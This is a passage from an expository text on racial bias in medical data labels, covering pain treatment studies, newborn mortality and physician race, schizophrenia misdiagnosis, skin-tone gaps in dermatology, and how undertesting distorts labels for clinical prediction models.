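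The physicians also rated Black patients as less likely than white patients to exaggerate their symptoms, the reverse of the suspicion described in research on pain. They judged Black patients to be of lower social standing, even though the patients' jobs and insurance matched. Changing race in a vignette therefore also changes what physicians assume about class, so an experiment of this kind measures the effects of both together.

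The physicians' answers had no consequences, and the Dartmouth researchers considered a referral rate of almost 90% implausibly high for a procedure with real risks. A lower referral rate does not necessarily mean worse care.

Other vignette experiments have found effects in both directions or none at all. The National Academies describe one by Weisse and colleagues on kidney stones and back pain. Male physicians prescribed twice as much hydrocodone, an opioid, to white patients as to Black patients, and female physicians did the reverse. An average over all the physicians would have hidden both effects. The systematic review *Implicit bias in healthcare professionals* includes an experiment in which the patient's race made no significant difference to 321 psychiatrists' diagnoses of major depression. In another, 524 clinicians recommended intrauterine contraception more often for poor Black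 and Hispanic women than for poor white women, but there was no racial difference among better-off patients.

A stronger test would send trained actors of different races to real clinics with the same complaint. The National Academies' committee found no such study in health care and thought the ethical and legal obstacles were large.

### Do measured attitudes predict treatment?

Researchers also try to measure bias directly, usually with the Implicit Association Test, a timed sorting task that measures how strongly a person links a group with a stereotype or with good or bad qualities. *Examining Potential Implicit Bias in Oncologist-Patient Communication (CONNECT)* (Duck, Augustin and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which 14 of 15 studies found implicit bias against minorities among health professionals.

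Such a result shows that the attitude is common, but not that it changes treatment. To show that it does, researchers need to find that clinicians with higher scores treat their Black and white patients more unequally. Duck and colleagues point out that most earlier studies were small and used trainees, and that the research relied mainly on hypothetical patients.

In a survey by van Ryn and Burke that the National Academies describe, 193 physicians rated 842 of their own heart patients. They rated Black patients as less intelligent, more likely to misuse drugs or alcohol and less likely to follow advice. These differences remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' income, education, illness and personality. The survey did not establish whether the physicians' opinions affected anyone's care.

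CONNECT is an attempt to fill this gap for cancer pain. It recruited 65 oncologists in New York and North Carolina and planned to record their visits with 325 patients who had advanced cancer. The researchers compare each oncologist's test score with the recorded discussions of pain, whether pain treatment followed guidelines, and how well the patients' pain was controlled. The oncologists take the test after the recordings, so it cannot make them self-conscious during the visits. Duck and colleagues planned to publish results in October 2026.

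The study has only 65 test scores, one per oncologist, to explain differences in treatment, and adding patients would not fix this weakness. Nearly all the oncologists are white. Doctors with higher scores may also differ in other ways, such as age or type of clinic. A correlation would make bias a more likely cause of unequal pain care but would not prove it, and a null result would not rule out a modest effect.

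### Newborn deaths in Florida

If bias affects care, patients might do better with a doctor of their own race. In *Physician-patient racial concordance and disparities in birthing mortality for newborns*, Greenwood, Hardeman and colleagues (2020) reported that Black newborns died more often than white newborns, but that the gap was half as large when the Black newborns had a Black physician. According to a University of Minnesota release, a reduction of this size would prevent about 1,400 deaths a year nationwide. A US Supreme Court justice mentioned the study in a 2023 dissent.

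Borjas and VerBruggen (2024), in *Physician–patient racial concordance and newborn mortality*, obtained the same Florida hospital records and closely reproduced the original numbers. Greenwood and colleagues had adjusted for the 65 most common diagnoses, among other factors, but not for birth weight below 1,500 grams. Such low birth weight is rare, and the diagnosis codes split it into 30 categories, none common enough to make the list. Yet in 2007, babies this small accounted for 81% of deaths among Black newborns in the United States.

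The table shows the estimated change in Black newborns' death rate when the physician is Black, beyond any change for white newborns. The estimates in the last three rows also adjust for insurance, date, hospital and the individual physician.

| Health conditions in the model | Change in death rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| No adjustment of any kind | −0.49 |
| 65 most common diagnoses (original study) | −0.13 |
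| Birth weight under 1,500 g, yes or no | −0.03 (not significant) |
| The 30 low-weight codes separately | −0.01 (not significant) |

The reason is that the two groups of physicians treated different babies. Among Black newborns, 3.4% of those with white physicians weighed under 1,500 grams, compared with 1.4% of those with Black physicians. White newborns showed almost no such difference. After adjusting for the difference among white newborns, the gap is about 2.1 percentage points. A very low weight raised the risk of death by about 18 points. Multiplying the two (0.021 × 18) gives 0.38 points, roughly three-quarters of the unadjusted effect of 0.49.

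Borjas and VerBruggen also tried adjusting for all 4,050 diagnoses in the records and again found no significant effect. They rely less on that model because some diagnoses, such as an infection caught in the hospital, might result from poor care after birth. Adjusting for these could hide a real difference between physicians, just as adjusting for the nurses' entries hid the gap in opioids. Birth weight is safe to use because staff record it before the newborn's physician could have any effect.

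The new estimates make a large benefit unlikely but do not rule out a small one. The standard error for the third row is 0.039, which gives a 95% interval of about −0.11 to +0.04, and the lower end is close to the original adjusted estimate. The result concerns only deaths of newborns in hospital, so it does not show whether patients of other ages communicate better with doctors of their own race.

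### The sceptics' case

Satel and Klick, in an essay for the Hoover Institution, an American think tank, reject what they call the "biased-doctor model". Their strongest argument is that Black and white patients often do not have the same doctors. In a study of more than 150,000 Medicare visits, 22% of physicians handled 80% of the visits by Black patients. These physicians were less likely to have passed their specialty's certification exam and more often had trouble getting access to good specialists. Death rates among very small newborns were 30% higher at hospitals that served mainly minority patients, and the increase was similar for Black and white babies.

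Differences between hospitals could explain some of the evidence on pain. In the MD Anderson study of cancer patients, white patients also had worse treatment at institutions with many minority patients. But giving morphine in an emergency department does not require the specialists and equipment needed to unblock an artery, only a decision to give it. The gap in opioids for children with fractures, described earlier, cannot come from differences between hospitals because it was found at a single Boston hospital. Better-equipped hospitals also do not always treat patients more equally. *Explaining Racial Disparities in Amputation Rates* cites research in which racial gaps in amputation were widest at hospitals with the greatest capacity to restore blood flow to a leg, where doctors had the most choice.

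Satel and Klick also use a comparison of patients treated by Black and white doctors. Among 40,000 Medicare patients with heart attacks, 38.4% of Black patients and 45.7% of white patients had catheterisation when their doctor was white. When their doctor was Black, the figures were 38.2% and 49.6%. If white doctors' bias caused the gap, it should have been smaller among Black doctors' patients, but it was larger.

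This is good evidence against hostility by white attending physicians, and against the idea that they refer fewer Black patients because they understand those patients less well. It does not rule out a stereotype that Black doctors share, since Black participants in experiments by Trawalter and colleagues also assumed that Black people feel less pain. Critics of the heart-attack study add that the cardiologists who performed the procedure were mostly white, whoever made the referral. The study's team thought it unlikely that Black physicians would go along with biased decisions, and noted that Black patients were no more likely to die over the next three years.

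Patients' choices also contribute to the gap. At one Detroit health system, 19% of Black patients and 5% of white patients refused surgery for operable lung cancer, although doctors offered it at similar rates. The National Academies' committee concluded that differences in refusal are generally small and do not fully explain racial gaps in care. Refusal is an especially weak explanation for the gap among the kidney-stone and back-pain patients whom Nguemeni Tiako and colleagues studied, because more Black than white participants wanted an opioid but went home without a prescription.

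Satel and Klick's last argument, that records omit clinical details, is convincing for heart disease, where Black patients' arteries are more often unsuitable for the procedure. It is less convincing for a broken arm or for cancer pain that two patients rate as equally severe.

*Unequal Treatment* is also somewhat more cautious than its critics suggest. They present it as having found that bias was a significant cause of the gaps. Its formal finding is that bias, stereotyping and uncertainty "may contribute", on "strong, but circumstantial evidence", and the committee said it had found no direct evidence of an effect on the quality of care. Part of the disagreement is not empirical. *American Medicine and the Politics of Race* (2005) argues that disputes over discrimination in medicine are also about how far people are responsible for their circumstances, and that research cannot settle that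 question.

For surgery and specialist care, differences between hospitals probably explain more of the racial gap than individual doctors' bias does. For opioids, a gap remains within hospitals, within insurers and among patients reporting the same pain, and clinicians' judgement is the most likely source of at least part of it. The gap left after adjustment may partly reflect patients' wishes and unrecorded facts about the injury, and it may exclude bias that entered through the variables used for adjustment, so it is not a measure of bias.

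### Access can bias a label too

The earlier example of a city with two hospitals showed that unequal access alone can bias a prescription label, and the size of that bias depends on where patients go. Suppose hospital A gives opioids to 60% of patients in severe pain and hospital B gives them to 90%, and neither treats patients differently because of race. Of 100 Black patients in severe pain, 70 go to A and 30 to B, so 69 receive an opioid (42 + 27). Of 100 white patients in severe pain, 30 go to A and 70 to B, so 81 receive one (18 + 63). The label therefore misses severe pain in 31 Black patients and 19 white patients.

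Balsa and McGuire argue that the right policy depends on what causes a disparity. The right way to repair a label also depends on the cause. Here, the difference between Black and white patients disappears when the developer compares patients within the same hospital. It would remain if biased nurses had caused it, as in the earlier example.

A model can also spread the effect of poor access to places where access is good. If its inputs are race and severity but not the hospital, a cut-off between the two groups' scores (0.69 and 0.81) would make it recommend against opioids for Black patients in severe pain at hospital B, even though doctors there had been treating them the same as everyone else.

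## Diagnoses that depend on the patient's race

A diagnosis code identifies a patient's disease more directly than a prescription does, but it often still depends on a doctor's judgement. Psychiatrists have no equivalent of the X-ray that confirms a broken arm, so they base their diagnoses on talking to the patient. A coder then turns the written diagnosis into the entry that a model later learns from. Dermatologists often diagnose by eye. If the patient's race changes what a doctor notices, or how much weight the doctor gives it, the code can be for the wrong disease, and usually nothing in the record will reveal the mistake.

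### Overdiagnosis, underdiagnosis and substitution

Hallucinations and delusions, together called psychosis, are the most conspicuous symptoms of schizophrenia, but they also occur in severe forms of depression and bipolar disorder. Psychiatrists must rule out these mood disorders before they diagnose schizophrenia, so they have to judge whether the patient has ever had psychosis without strong mood symptoms. A mistake can put a patient in any of the wrong cells below.

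| True state | Label: schizophrenia | Label: mood disorder | Label: neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schizophrenia | Correct | Substitution | Underdiagnosis |
| Mood disorder | Substitution | Correct | Underdiagnosis |
| Neither | Overdiagnosis | Overdiagnosis | Correct |

The last column also contains patients who have an illness that nobody tested for. Substitution is the most awkward error for a developer because it corrupts two labels at once. If a man with bipolar disorder is coded as having schizophrenia, he is a false positive for a model that detects schizophrenia and a false negative for one that detects bipolar disorder. *Racial differences in the major clinical symptom domains of bipolar disorder*, a study of how the illness presents, suggests that clinicians may underdiagnose it in Black patients by attributing its symptoms to schizophrenia or depression.

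*Meta-analysis of Black vs. White racial disparity in schizophrenia diagnosis* (Olbert, Nagendra and Buck, 2018) pooled 55 American studies and found that Black people's odds of a schizophrenia diagnosis were 2.42 times those of white people (95% confidence interval 1.59 to 3.66). A newer meta-analysis, *Ethnoracial Risk Variation Across the Psychosis Continuum in the US* (van der Ven, Olino and colleagues, 2024), found an odds ratio of 2.07 (1.64 to 2.61). Both found that results varied widely between studies. The gap is well established, but as with the nurses' pain entries, the counts alone cannot show whether the labels are wrong.

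### Diagnosis without knowing the patient's race

To check the labels, researchers need a second opinion from someone who does not know the patient's race. In *Ethnicity and Diagnosis in Patients With Affective Disorders*, Strakowski, Keck and colleagues (2003) did this for 195 Black and white patients with psychosis at a Cincinnati hospital. The hospital psychiatrist diagnosed each patient, and so did a researcher using a structured interview, which covers the official criteria in a set order. Two expert psychiatrists who did not know the patient's race then agreed on a third diagnosis from the interview transcript and medical records.

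Before the experts read anything, one Black and one white investigator removed every reference to ethnicity and rewrote the patients' speech in the neutral English of a Midwestern newscaster. The experts' guesses of each patient's race were no better than chance.

The experts diagnosed a mood disorder in 79 patients. The table shows how many of these patients the hospital psychiatrists and the interviewers, who knew the patients' race, had labelled with schizophrenia or a related psychotic disorder instead. (The counts include schizoaffective disorder, which combines features of schizophrenia and a mood disorder.)

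| Who made the diagnosis | Black men (17) | Black women (22) | White men (25) | White women (15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital psychiatrist | 8 (47%) | 2 (9%) | 4 (16%) | 3 (20%) |
| Structured interviewer | 8 (47%) | 3 (14%) | 3 (12%) | 2 (13%) |

The excess appears only in Black men and is based on eight patients at one hospital. Strakowski and colleagues had expected to explain it by "first-rank" symptoms, such as hearing voices that comment on one's behaviour, which psychiatrists once treated as a sign of schizophrenia. Adjusting for these symptoms barely changed the excess.

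The experts could be the ones who were wrong, since they never met the patients. Rewriting a patient's speech might also have removed disorganised language, which is a symptom of schizophrenia. Strakowski and colleagues reply that the experts had nearly all the same information, including a description of each patient's behaviour. The hospital psychiatrists and the interviewers also often disagreed about which Black men had schizophrenia (their agreement was 57%). If the illness had been obvious to anyone who met these men, the two groups would probably have agreed more often.

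A more basic limit is that all 79 patients had a mood disorder according to the experts. The results can therefore show clinicians diagnosing schizophrenia in patients with a mood disorder, but not whether they also missed true schizophrenia more often in one group, which would affect the overall gap.

In *Influence of Patient Race and Ethnicity on Clinical Assessment* (2012), Gara, Vega and colleagues had blinded experts assess 610 patients at six American medical centres. According to Healio's *Schizophrenia diagnoses confounded by race* (2012), all the patients had significant mood symptoms, and editors blinded the experts by deleting names, places and turns of phrase that might signal ethnicity. Black patients' odds of a clinical diagnosis of schizophrenia were 2.7 times those of white patients (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 5.1), after adjustment for whether the blinded experts had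 found a serious mood disorder.

Black and white patients in this study had equally severe depression and mania, but Black patients had more severe psychosis. The analysis adjusted for age, sex, income, education, site and the experts' diagnosis, but not for the severity of psychosis. Some of the odds ratio of 2.7 may therefore reflect how ill the patients were rather than how clinicians reacted to their race.

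### Mood symptoms that clinicians overlook

A follow-up study, *A Naturalistic Study of Racial Disparities in Diagnoses* (2018), looked for overlooked depression in routine clinic records. Outpatient clinics in New Jersey had begun to give every new patient a nine-item depression questionnaire. Among patients whom psychiatrists had diagnosed with schizophrenia, 8 of 43 Black patients (19%) and 2 of 80 white patients (3%) scored in the range for moderately severe or severe depression (P = 0.003). The study attributes this difference to clinicians giving too little weight to mood symptoms in Black patients.

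The evidence for this is thin. Only half to two-thirds of people who score that high have major depression, so perhaps four or five of the eight Black patients had it. Some may have had both schizophrenia and depression, and the records did not show which symptoms came first. The clinics also diagnosed schizophrenia at similar rates in Black patients (7.2%, 43 of 599) and white patients (7.6%, 80 of 1,058). Individual labels could still be wrong, but data from these clinics are unlikely to reveal the cause of the national gap.

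In a much larger study, *Bias Detection in Emergency Psychiatry*, Valentine, Lepow and colleagues (2026) tried to measure clinicians' attitudes by using a language model to label sentences in the notes of 29,005 emergency psychiatric patients as negative, neutral or positive. Patients with a higher share of negative sentences were more likely to have a schizophrenia diagnosis, and including that share in the analysis weakened the association between race and diagnosis. Valentine and colleagues treat the share as a measure of exposure to clinician bias. But it may simply reflect more severe illness, because an accurate description of a frightened, confused patient also reads as negative, especially as the prompt asked the model to respond as the patient would.

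### Whether structured interviews shrink the gap

If clinicians misdiagnose Black patients because they skip questions about mood, a fixed set of questions should help. Olbert and colleagues found an odds ratio of 2.43 in studies that used unstructured assessments and 1.77 in those that used structured ones, but the difference is not statistically significant. Structured assessment may have a small effect, as their power analysis suggests, but it clearly does not remove the gap. In van der Ven's review, all seven studies that compared Black and white people using research instruments found higher rates of schizophrenia among Black people.

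Structured assessment was also a loose category. *The weaponization of medicine*, a review of psychosis care for Black patients, notes that the category included semi-structured interviews and symptom checklists, and that nobody knows whether culturally informed interviews would do better.

Structured interviews standardise the questions, but the interviewer still has to interpret the answers. In Cincinnati, the structured interviewers and the blinded experts worked from the same interviews and records. The interviewers recorded that 47% of the Black men had had psychosis without significant mood symptoms, while the experts recorded this for 15%. The interviewers thought that 24% had had periods of recovery, and the experts thought that 59% had. The interviewers also knew the clinicians' working diagnosis, which may have influenced them.

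Clinicians can also go wrong earlier, when they gather information. In an article for MDedge, a medical news site, Strakowski describes a study of 99 emergency patients in which clinicians' diagnoses differed from researchers' more often for Black patients. The differences linked to ethnicity arose because clinicians had recorded different information, not because they had applied the criteria differently. A structured interview can fill in missing information but can't correct a skewed reading of it, which would explain why the gap narrows only a little.

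### The case that part of the gap is real

British researchers have argued that Black people in England really do develop psychosis more often. Tortelli, Errazuriz and colleagues (2015) reviewed studies published between 1950 and 2013 in *Schizophrenia and other psychotic disorders in Caribbean-born migrants and their descendants*. New cases of schizophrenia were 4.7 times as common among Black Caribbean people as in the comparison population (95% confidence interval 3.9 to 5.7). Study quality improved over the decades, but the size of the gap did not depend on it.

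Counting other psychotic illnesses as well as schizophrenia is a better test for misdiagnosis than counting schizophrenia alone. In a hypothetical example, two groups of 100,000 people each have 20 new cases of schizophrenia and 20 of mood disorder with psychosis a year. If clinicians mislabel half of one group's mood disorders as schizophrenia, that group's records will show 30 cases of schizophrenia and 10 of mood disorder. If hardship instead makes both illnesses 1.5 times as common in that group, its records will show 30 of each. The schizophrenia count is the same either way, so only the mood disorder count can distinguish misdiagnosis from the effect of hardship.

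The English data fit the second pattern, because Tortelli and colleagues found higher rates of both schizophrenia and bipolar disorder among Black Caribbean people. If clinicians had only been diagnosing schizophrenia in place of bipolar disorder, they would have recorded fewer cases of bipolar disorder.

Blinded diagnosis did not remove the gap in England either. In a large study of first episodes of psychosis from 1997 to 1999, a panel that did not know the patients' ethnicity agreed on the diagnoses, according to *Examining evidence for neighbourhood variation in the duration of untreated psychosis*. Psychotic disorders were 6.7 times as common among Black Caribbean people as among white British people (95% confidence interval 5.4 to 8.3). As in Cincinnati, the panel relied on information that other people had gathered.

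Tortelli and colleagues list poverty, discrimination and social isolation among the possible causes of the higher rates. In East London, adjusting for socioeconomic status reduced the ratio for all psychotic disorders from 4.0 to 2.7. Rates in the Caribbean appear to be lower than among migrants to England, which suggests that something about migration or life in England contributes to the difference. *Where next for understanding race/ethnic inequalities in severe mental illness*, a British review, also reports a risk ratio of 2.5 for white minority groups, which a stereotype about Black patients cannot explain.

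In American surveys that van der Ven and colleagues reviewed, 15.3% of Black adults, 13.6% of Latino adults and 9.7% of white adults reported psychotic experiences such as hearing voices. These self-reports do not depend on a clinician's judgement, but they predict diagnoses poorly, because Latino people did not have a clearly higher rate of schizophrenia than white people (odds ratio 1.12, 95% confidence interval 0.74 to 1.69). Gara and colleagues add that clinical diagnosis rates among Black Americans are higher than expected from population surveys.

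The two accounts are compatible. Most of the English gap probably reflects a real difference in illness, since it is large, extends to bipolar disorder and remains when diagnosis is blinded. In the United States, the blinded studies indicate that some substitution is likely, particularly among Black men with mood disorders, but they are too small and selective to show how much of the gap it explains.

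To settle the question, researchers would need blinded diagnoses of everyone with psychosis in a defined population, including those whom clinicians had diagnosed with a mood disorder. They could then count every combination of clinicians' and blinded diagnoses for each race. Adjusting for poverty would not be enough, because poverty might make people ill or change how clinicians see them. Even blinded diagnoses are an imperfect standard, because blinding hides the patient's culture, which Strakowski and colleagues warn that a clinician needs to know to interpret symptoms correctly.

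How a developer should use the diagnosis codes depends on whether Black patients' higher rate of schizophrenia diagnoses partly reflects a real difference in illness. If it does, forcing a model to predict equal rates would make it miss schizophrenia in Black patients.

### Skin disease: errors of the eye

Doctors' attitudes matter less when they see only a photograph of a rash. In *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*, Groh, Badri and colleagues (2024) showed doctors from 39 countries single images of skin diseases, without names or medical histories, and asked for up to three possible diagnoses. The images covered 46 diseases and were spread almost evenly across skin tones. Dermatologists included the right disease among their answers 38% of the time, and primary care doctors 19%. Across all participants, accuracy was four percentage points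 lower on dark skin than on light skin.

The gap was much larger than average for some diseases. Dermatologists' first choice was right less often on dark skin than on light skin, by 20 percentage points for Lyme disease, 19 for pityriasis rosea (a common rash) and 18 for atopic dermatitis (eczema). The Lyme rash is typically a red or pink bullseye on light skin but can look brown, black or purple on dark skin. A doctor who does not recognise Lyme disease will often name another rash, so many of these errors would be substitutions of one disease for another.

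Groh and colleagues then showed the doctors a suggestion from an AI model. The model's accuracy was only 47%, but its help raised the share of correct first choices on the eight main diseases from 27% to 36% among dermatologists and from 13% to 22% among primary care doctors. Although the model was about equally accurate on every skin tone, its help widened the accuracy gap between light and dark skin by five percentage points among primary care doctors. The gap did not widen significantly among dermatologists. Groh and colleagues suggest that primary care doctors know less about what they can rule out on dark skin, so they make less use of good advice.

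Unfamiliarity with dark skin explains these results better than hostility does. Primary care doctors who saw mostly white patients were seven points less accurate on dark skin than on light. Ding, Chin and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy in dermatology across skin tones*, reviewed 16 studies and found lower accuracy on dark skin in 11, higher in three and no significant difference in two. Doctors tended to do as well or better on dark skin with diseases that change the skin's pigment or are more common in darker-skinned people. The assessors' own skin type made no significant difference. In one study, students did better on dark skin than on light after their course had added many more images of dark skin.

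Redness may also be harder to see on dark skin, however much experience a doctor has. A study in a place where most patients have dark skin could separate doctors' inexperience from difficulty that comes with the image itself, but none of the 16 studies took place in such a setting. Ding and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence as very low, and only one of the studies tested AI assistance.

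The same difficulty affects labels that experts create specifically for AI. *When Annotation Patterns Are Learned* (Li, Bigliardi-Qi and colleagues, 2026) examined SkinCon, a set of photographs that dermatologists labelled for signs such as redness and scaling. The study compared images of the same disease, so the mix of diseases could not explain differences between skin tones. The odds that dermatologists labelled redness were 0.17 times as high on dark skin as on light (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.23), while the odds for darkened patches were 6.2 times as high. Labels for scaling and small raised bumps, which do not depend on colour, did not clearly differ between skin tones.

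The redness gap most plausibly reflects what the experts could see, but the gap in darkened patches may be partly real, because inflammation leaves such marks more often on darker skin. Li and colleagues checked the labels against captions that other dermatologists had approved, to confirm that the labels had missed redness. The result was inconclusive (odds ratio 0.93, with an interval from 0.16 to 1.81), and those dermatologists had looked at the same photographs, so they could have missed faint redness too.

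## Patients who are never tested and are counted as healthy

Some labels in medical data are wrong because nobody tested the patient. Suppose two patients arrive at a hospital with the same fever, and both have bacteria in their blood. A doctor orders a blood culture, which checks whether bacteria grow from a blood sample, for only one of them. That patient's record shows a positive result, and the other patient's record shows no result. Developers who want to predict infection need a label for both patients, and they usually enter "no infection" for the second.

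### How "no result" becomes "no disease"

Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022), in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, explain that developers count untested patients as negative because a model trained only on tested patients might work only for the small share whom doctors test. They list models for sepsis and hospital-acquired infections that do this. Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, cite six models that do the same.

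Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. Its standard definition requires a suspected infection, and because doctors rarely record their suspicions, developers infer them from orders for tests and drugs. *Resolving Prognostic Heterogeneity Among Patients with Identical Illness Severity Scores in Sepsis* (2026) counts an infection as suspected when staff ordered both a culture and an anti-infective drug within a set time. *Rare Event Early Detection* (2026), a dataset of trauma patients, requires a blood culture order within five days of starting antibiotics. *Stable Prediction of Adverse Events in Medical Time-Series Data* (2025) requires a blood culture "regardless of the results", along with 72 hours of antibiotics. Under all three rules, a patient whose infection nobody suspected cannot be counted as having sepsis, however ill they were.

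These rules can also label too many patients as ill. *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making* (2025) notes that the criteria for sepsis in children count a test order as a suspected infection, although doctors are known to overuse such tests. If doctors test one group too readily, that group may get too many positive labels.

### Disparate censorship and undertesting

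Chang and colleagues describe each patient with five variables. Three are the group, true state and label, written *A*, *Y* and *L* as before. The other two are *X*, the information the model receives (such as age and symptoms), and *T*, which is 1 if the patient had the test and 0 otherwise. If the test is perfectly accurate,

*L* = *Y* × *T*,

so only patients who are both ill and tested have a positive label. Among ill patients, the chance of a wrong label is simply the chance of going untested:

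P(*L* = 0 | *Y* = 1, *A* = *a*) = P(*T* = 0 | *Y* = 1, *A* = *a*).

Label bias therefore appears whenever doctors test ill patients in one group less often than ill patients in another.

Disparate censorship means that the groups' overall testing rates differ. Undertesting means that doctors test one group less often than another at the same risk of disease. If *r* is that risk, group 1 is undertested relative to group 0 when

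∫ max(0, P(*T* = 1 | *r*, *A* = 0) − P(*T* = 1 | *r*, *A* = 1)) d*r* > 0.

Disparate censorship and undertesting can each occur without the other. A younger group may need fewer tests, which produces disparate censorship without undertesting. If two groups are tested at the same rate but one is sicker, doctors may be undertesting the sicker group. The formula for undertesting counts only the gaps that disadvantage group 1, so each group can be undertested relative to the other at different levels of risk. Undertesting corrupts labels only if some of the untested patients are ill.

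### When undertesting makes a model worse for one group

Chang and colleagues judge a model mainly by its AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen ill patient above a randomly chosen healthy one. They compute the AUC within each group and also between groups, comparing ill patients in one with healthy patients in the other.

They consider three settings. In the first, the groups have the same mix of symptoms and other characteristics, which carry the same risk in both groups. Undertesting then creates no gap in performance between the groups, because the model cannot tell them apart and the missed cases lower everyone's scores equally. In the second, the same symptoms carry the same risk, but high-risk symptoms are more common in one group. In the third, the groups have the same mix of symptoms, but the symptoms carry different risks, as when a heart attack presents differently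 in women and men.

An invented example shows the difference between the first two settings. A hospital sees 200 Black and 200 white patients, all with either severe or mild symptoms. Of those with severe symptoms, 30% have an infection, compared with 20% of those with mild symptoms. Doctors test every white patient and half of the Black patients, whatever their symptoms. The model receives the symptoms but not the patient's race.

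| Patients with severe symptoms | True risk, Black patients | True risk, white patients | Average score, Black patients | Average score, white patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of each group | 25% | 25% | 19% | 19% |
| 90% of Black, 10% of white patients | 29% | 21% | 17% | 19% |
| 10% of Black, 90% of white patients | 21% | 29% | 13% | 27% |

In the first row, the scores are too low for everyone, but equally so. In the second row, 60 of the 200 patients with severe symptoms are infected. Doctors find 33 of these infections, so the model gives patients with severe symptoms a score of 16.5%. Doctors find 38 of the 40 infections among patients with mild symptoms, so the model gives them a score of 19%. The model therefore ranks patients with mild symptoms above those with severe symptoms, and white patients above Black patients who are at higher risk.

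In the third row, where the undertested group is the one at lower risk, the model still ranks severe symptoms above mild ones. This matches a theorem by Chang and colleagues that there is no ranking gap in such cases if doctors test everyone above some level of risk. But the model scores mild symptoms at 11% although the true risk is 20%, so a hospital that followed up only patients with scores above 15% would skip nine in ten of its Black patients.

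In simulations, Chang and colleagues kept the low-risk group fully tested and made doctors increasingly reluctant to test the high-risk group. The gap in AUC between the groups grew from 0.7 to 5.0 percentage points. The fully tested group's AUC fell more, from 98.3% to 85.0%, while the undertested group's fell from 99.0% to 90.0%. The same model scored both groups, so missing labels in one group worsened the ranking in the other. When the simulated doctors undertested the low-risk group instead, the gap stayed at about one percentage point.

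When the same symptoms carry different risks in different groups, the gap disappears only if doctors prioritize patients for testing by their true order of risk within each group. If doctors choose which women to test for a heart attack by looking for symptoms typical of men, they will miss some of the women at highest risk, and the model will learn the wrong order of risk.

The reassuring result for identical groups also holds only if the model's inputs don't reveal the patient's group. If the model in the first row of the table also received race, it would estimate every Black patient's risk at half its true value. Removing race may not be enough, because other inputs can act as proxies for it.

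### Testing rates in American hospitals

Chang and colleagues looked for disparate censorship in MIMIC-IV, the Boston hospital database. They compared 337,630 admissions of white patients with 80,293 of Black patients. Doctors ordered seven of nine common tests significantly less often for Black patients. They ordered blood cultures, which are used directly in sepsis labels, in 15.2% of white patients' admissions and 13.0% of Black patients'. For complete blood counts, the figures were 73.7% and 68.2%.

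These are raw rates, so they show disparate censorship but not undertesting. Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues (2024), in *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias*, made a fairer comparison by pairing Black and white emergency patients at the Boston hospital and one in Michigan by age, sex, main complaint and triage score. In Boston, pairing shrank the gap in blood count testing from 9.1 percentage points to 1.7. White patients were still slightly more likely to have blood cultures (10.3% against 9.5%), but Black patients were more likely to have troponin tests, which detect heart damage (19.3% against 17.2%). The results in Michigan were similar.

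Pairing also has weaknesses. Nurses may assign triage scores differently by race, although pairing without the score gave similar results. Only 51% of Black patients' visits in Boston had a match. The study could not determine which testing rate was right, so the extra tests for white patients may have been unnecessary.

Among patients who already meet the criteria for sepsis, Black patients can be tested more often than white patients. Abu Hussein, Pradhan and colleagues (2025), in *Potential source of bias in AI models*, studied 15,601 such patients in Boston intensive care units. Black patients were slightly more likely than white patients to have a test for lactate, a marker of severe sepsis, on the first day (odds ratio 1.19, 95% confidence interval 1.06 to 1.34). But patients entered the study only if someone suspected an infection. If doctors overlook milder infections in Black patients,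 the Black patients in the study will be sicker and need more tests.

### Testing everyone

Hospital records cannot show how many untested patients were ill. To count them, researchers need a test that everyone had, whether or not a doctor suspected illness. The UK Biobank, a research project that enrolled about 500,000 volunteers between 2006 and 2010, took blood from every participant. Jeong, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Is Not the Disease*, used the blood results to check the medical records of 186,449 participants. Each test had usable results for about 175,000 to 178,000 of them.

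They looked for blood sugar in the diabetes range, poor kidney function on two separate markers, and haemoglobin low enough to indicate anaemia. They then checked whether each participant already had a diagnosis or relevant treatment on record, including any the participant reported at enrolment. The deprivation rows below compare the least and most deprived fifths of participants.

| | Diabetes | Kidney disease | Anaemia |
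|---|---|---|---|
| Participants with a result in the disease range | 6,663 | 1,967 | 7,600 |
| Share with no record at enrolment | 19% | 32% | 62% |
| Share of those unrecorded who gained a record within five years | 81% | 55% | 31% |
| Already recorded: white participants | 82% | 67% | 36% |
| Already recorded: non-white participants | 78% | 79% | 57% |
| Already recorded: least deprived | 80% | 66% | 34% |
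| Already recorded: most deprived | 81% | 69% | 45% |

A patient with an abnormal result but no recorded diagnosis may not have the disease. One blood sample cannot establish a diagnosis, and a doctor may reasonably ignore a borderline result. Of the participants who had an anaemia-range result and still had no record of anaemia when retested some years later, only 26% were still in that range. Severe cases were also more likely to be recorded. Within five years, 54% of participants furthest below the haemoglobin threshold had a record of anaemia, compared with 23% of those just below it.

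Even so, doctors' caution about borderline results probably does not explain everything. After a family doctor's own test first showed low haemoglobin, only 38% of participants had anaemia recorded within a year. The figure was 37% for poor kidney function and 81% for diabetes. Many of these people therefore had an abnormal test result on file but no diagnosis code, and a developer who relies on codes would count them as healthy.

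### Anaemia in non-white participants

Jeong and colleagues found that records missed anaemia more often in white participants than in non-white participants, the reverse of what the evidence on pain and testing might lead a developer to expect. Among participants with anaemia-range results, the records missed 64% of those who were white and 43% of those who were non-white. They also missed fewer of the most deprived participants than of the least deprived. Among those without a record at enrolment, 44% of non-white participants and 30% of white participants gained one within five years.

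Differences in severity did not explain this. Inherited blood disorders such as sickle-cell disease are more common in non-white participants and are coded as anaemia, but excluding them reduced the five-year gap only from 14 to 11 percentage points. Jeong and colleagues could not say why the groups differed. One possible reason is more contact with doctors, since participants who had had a blood count in the previous year were also more likely to gain a record.

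Kidney disease was also recorded more often in non-white participants, but that comparison includes only 102 of them. Diabetes was recorded slightly less often in non-white participants than in white ones. "Non-white" here combines Asian, Black, mixed, Chinese and other participants, so the figures do not show results for each group separately.

If a developer assumed that records always undercount disease in non-white patients, and raised those patients' predicted risk to compensate, the error for anaemia would get worse. Developers have to measure the direction of label bias for each disease and population.

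### What the missing records cost a model

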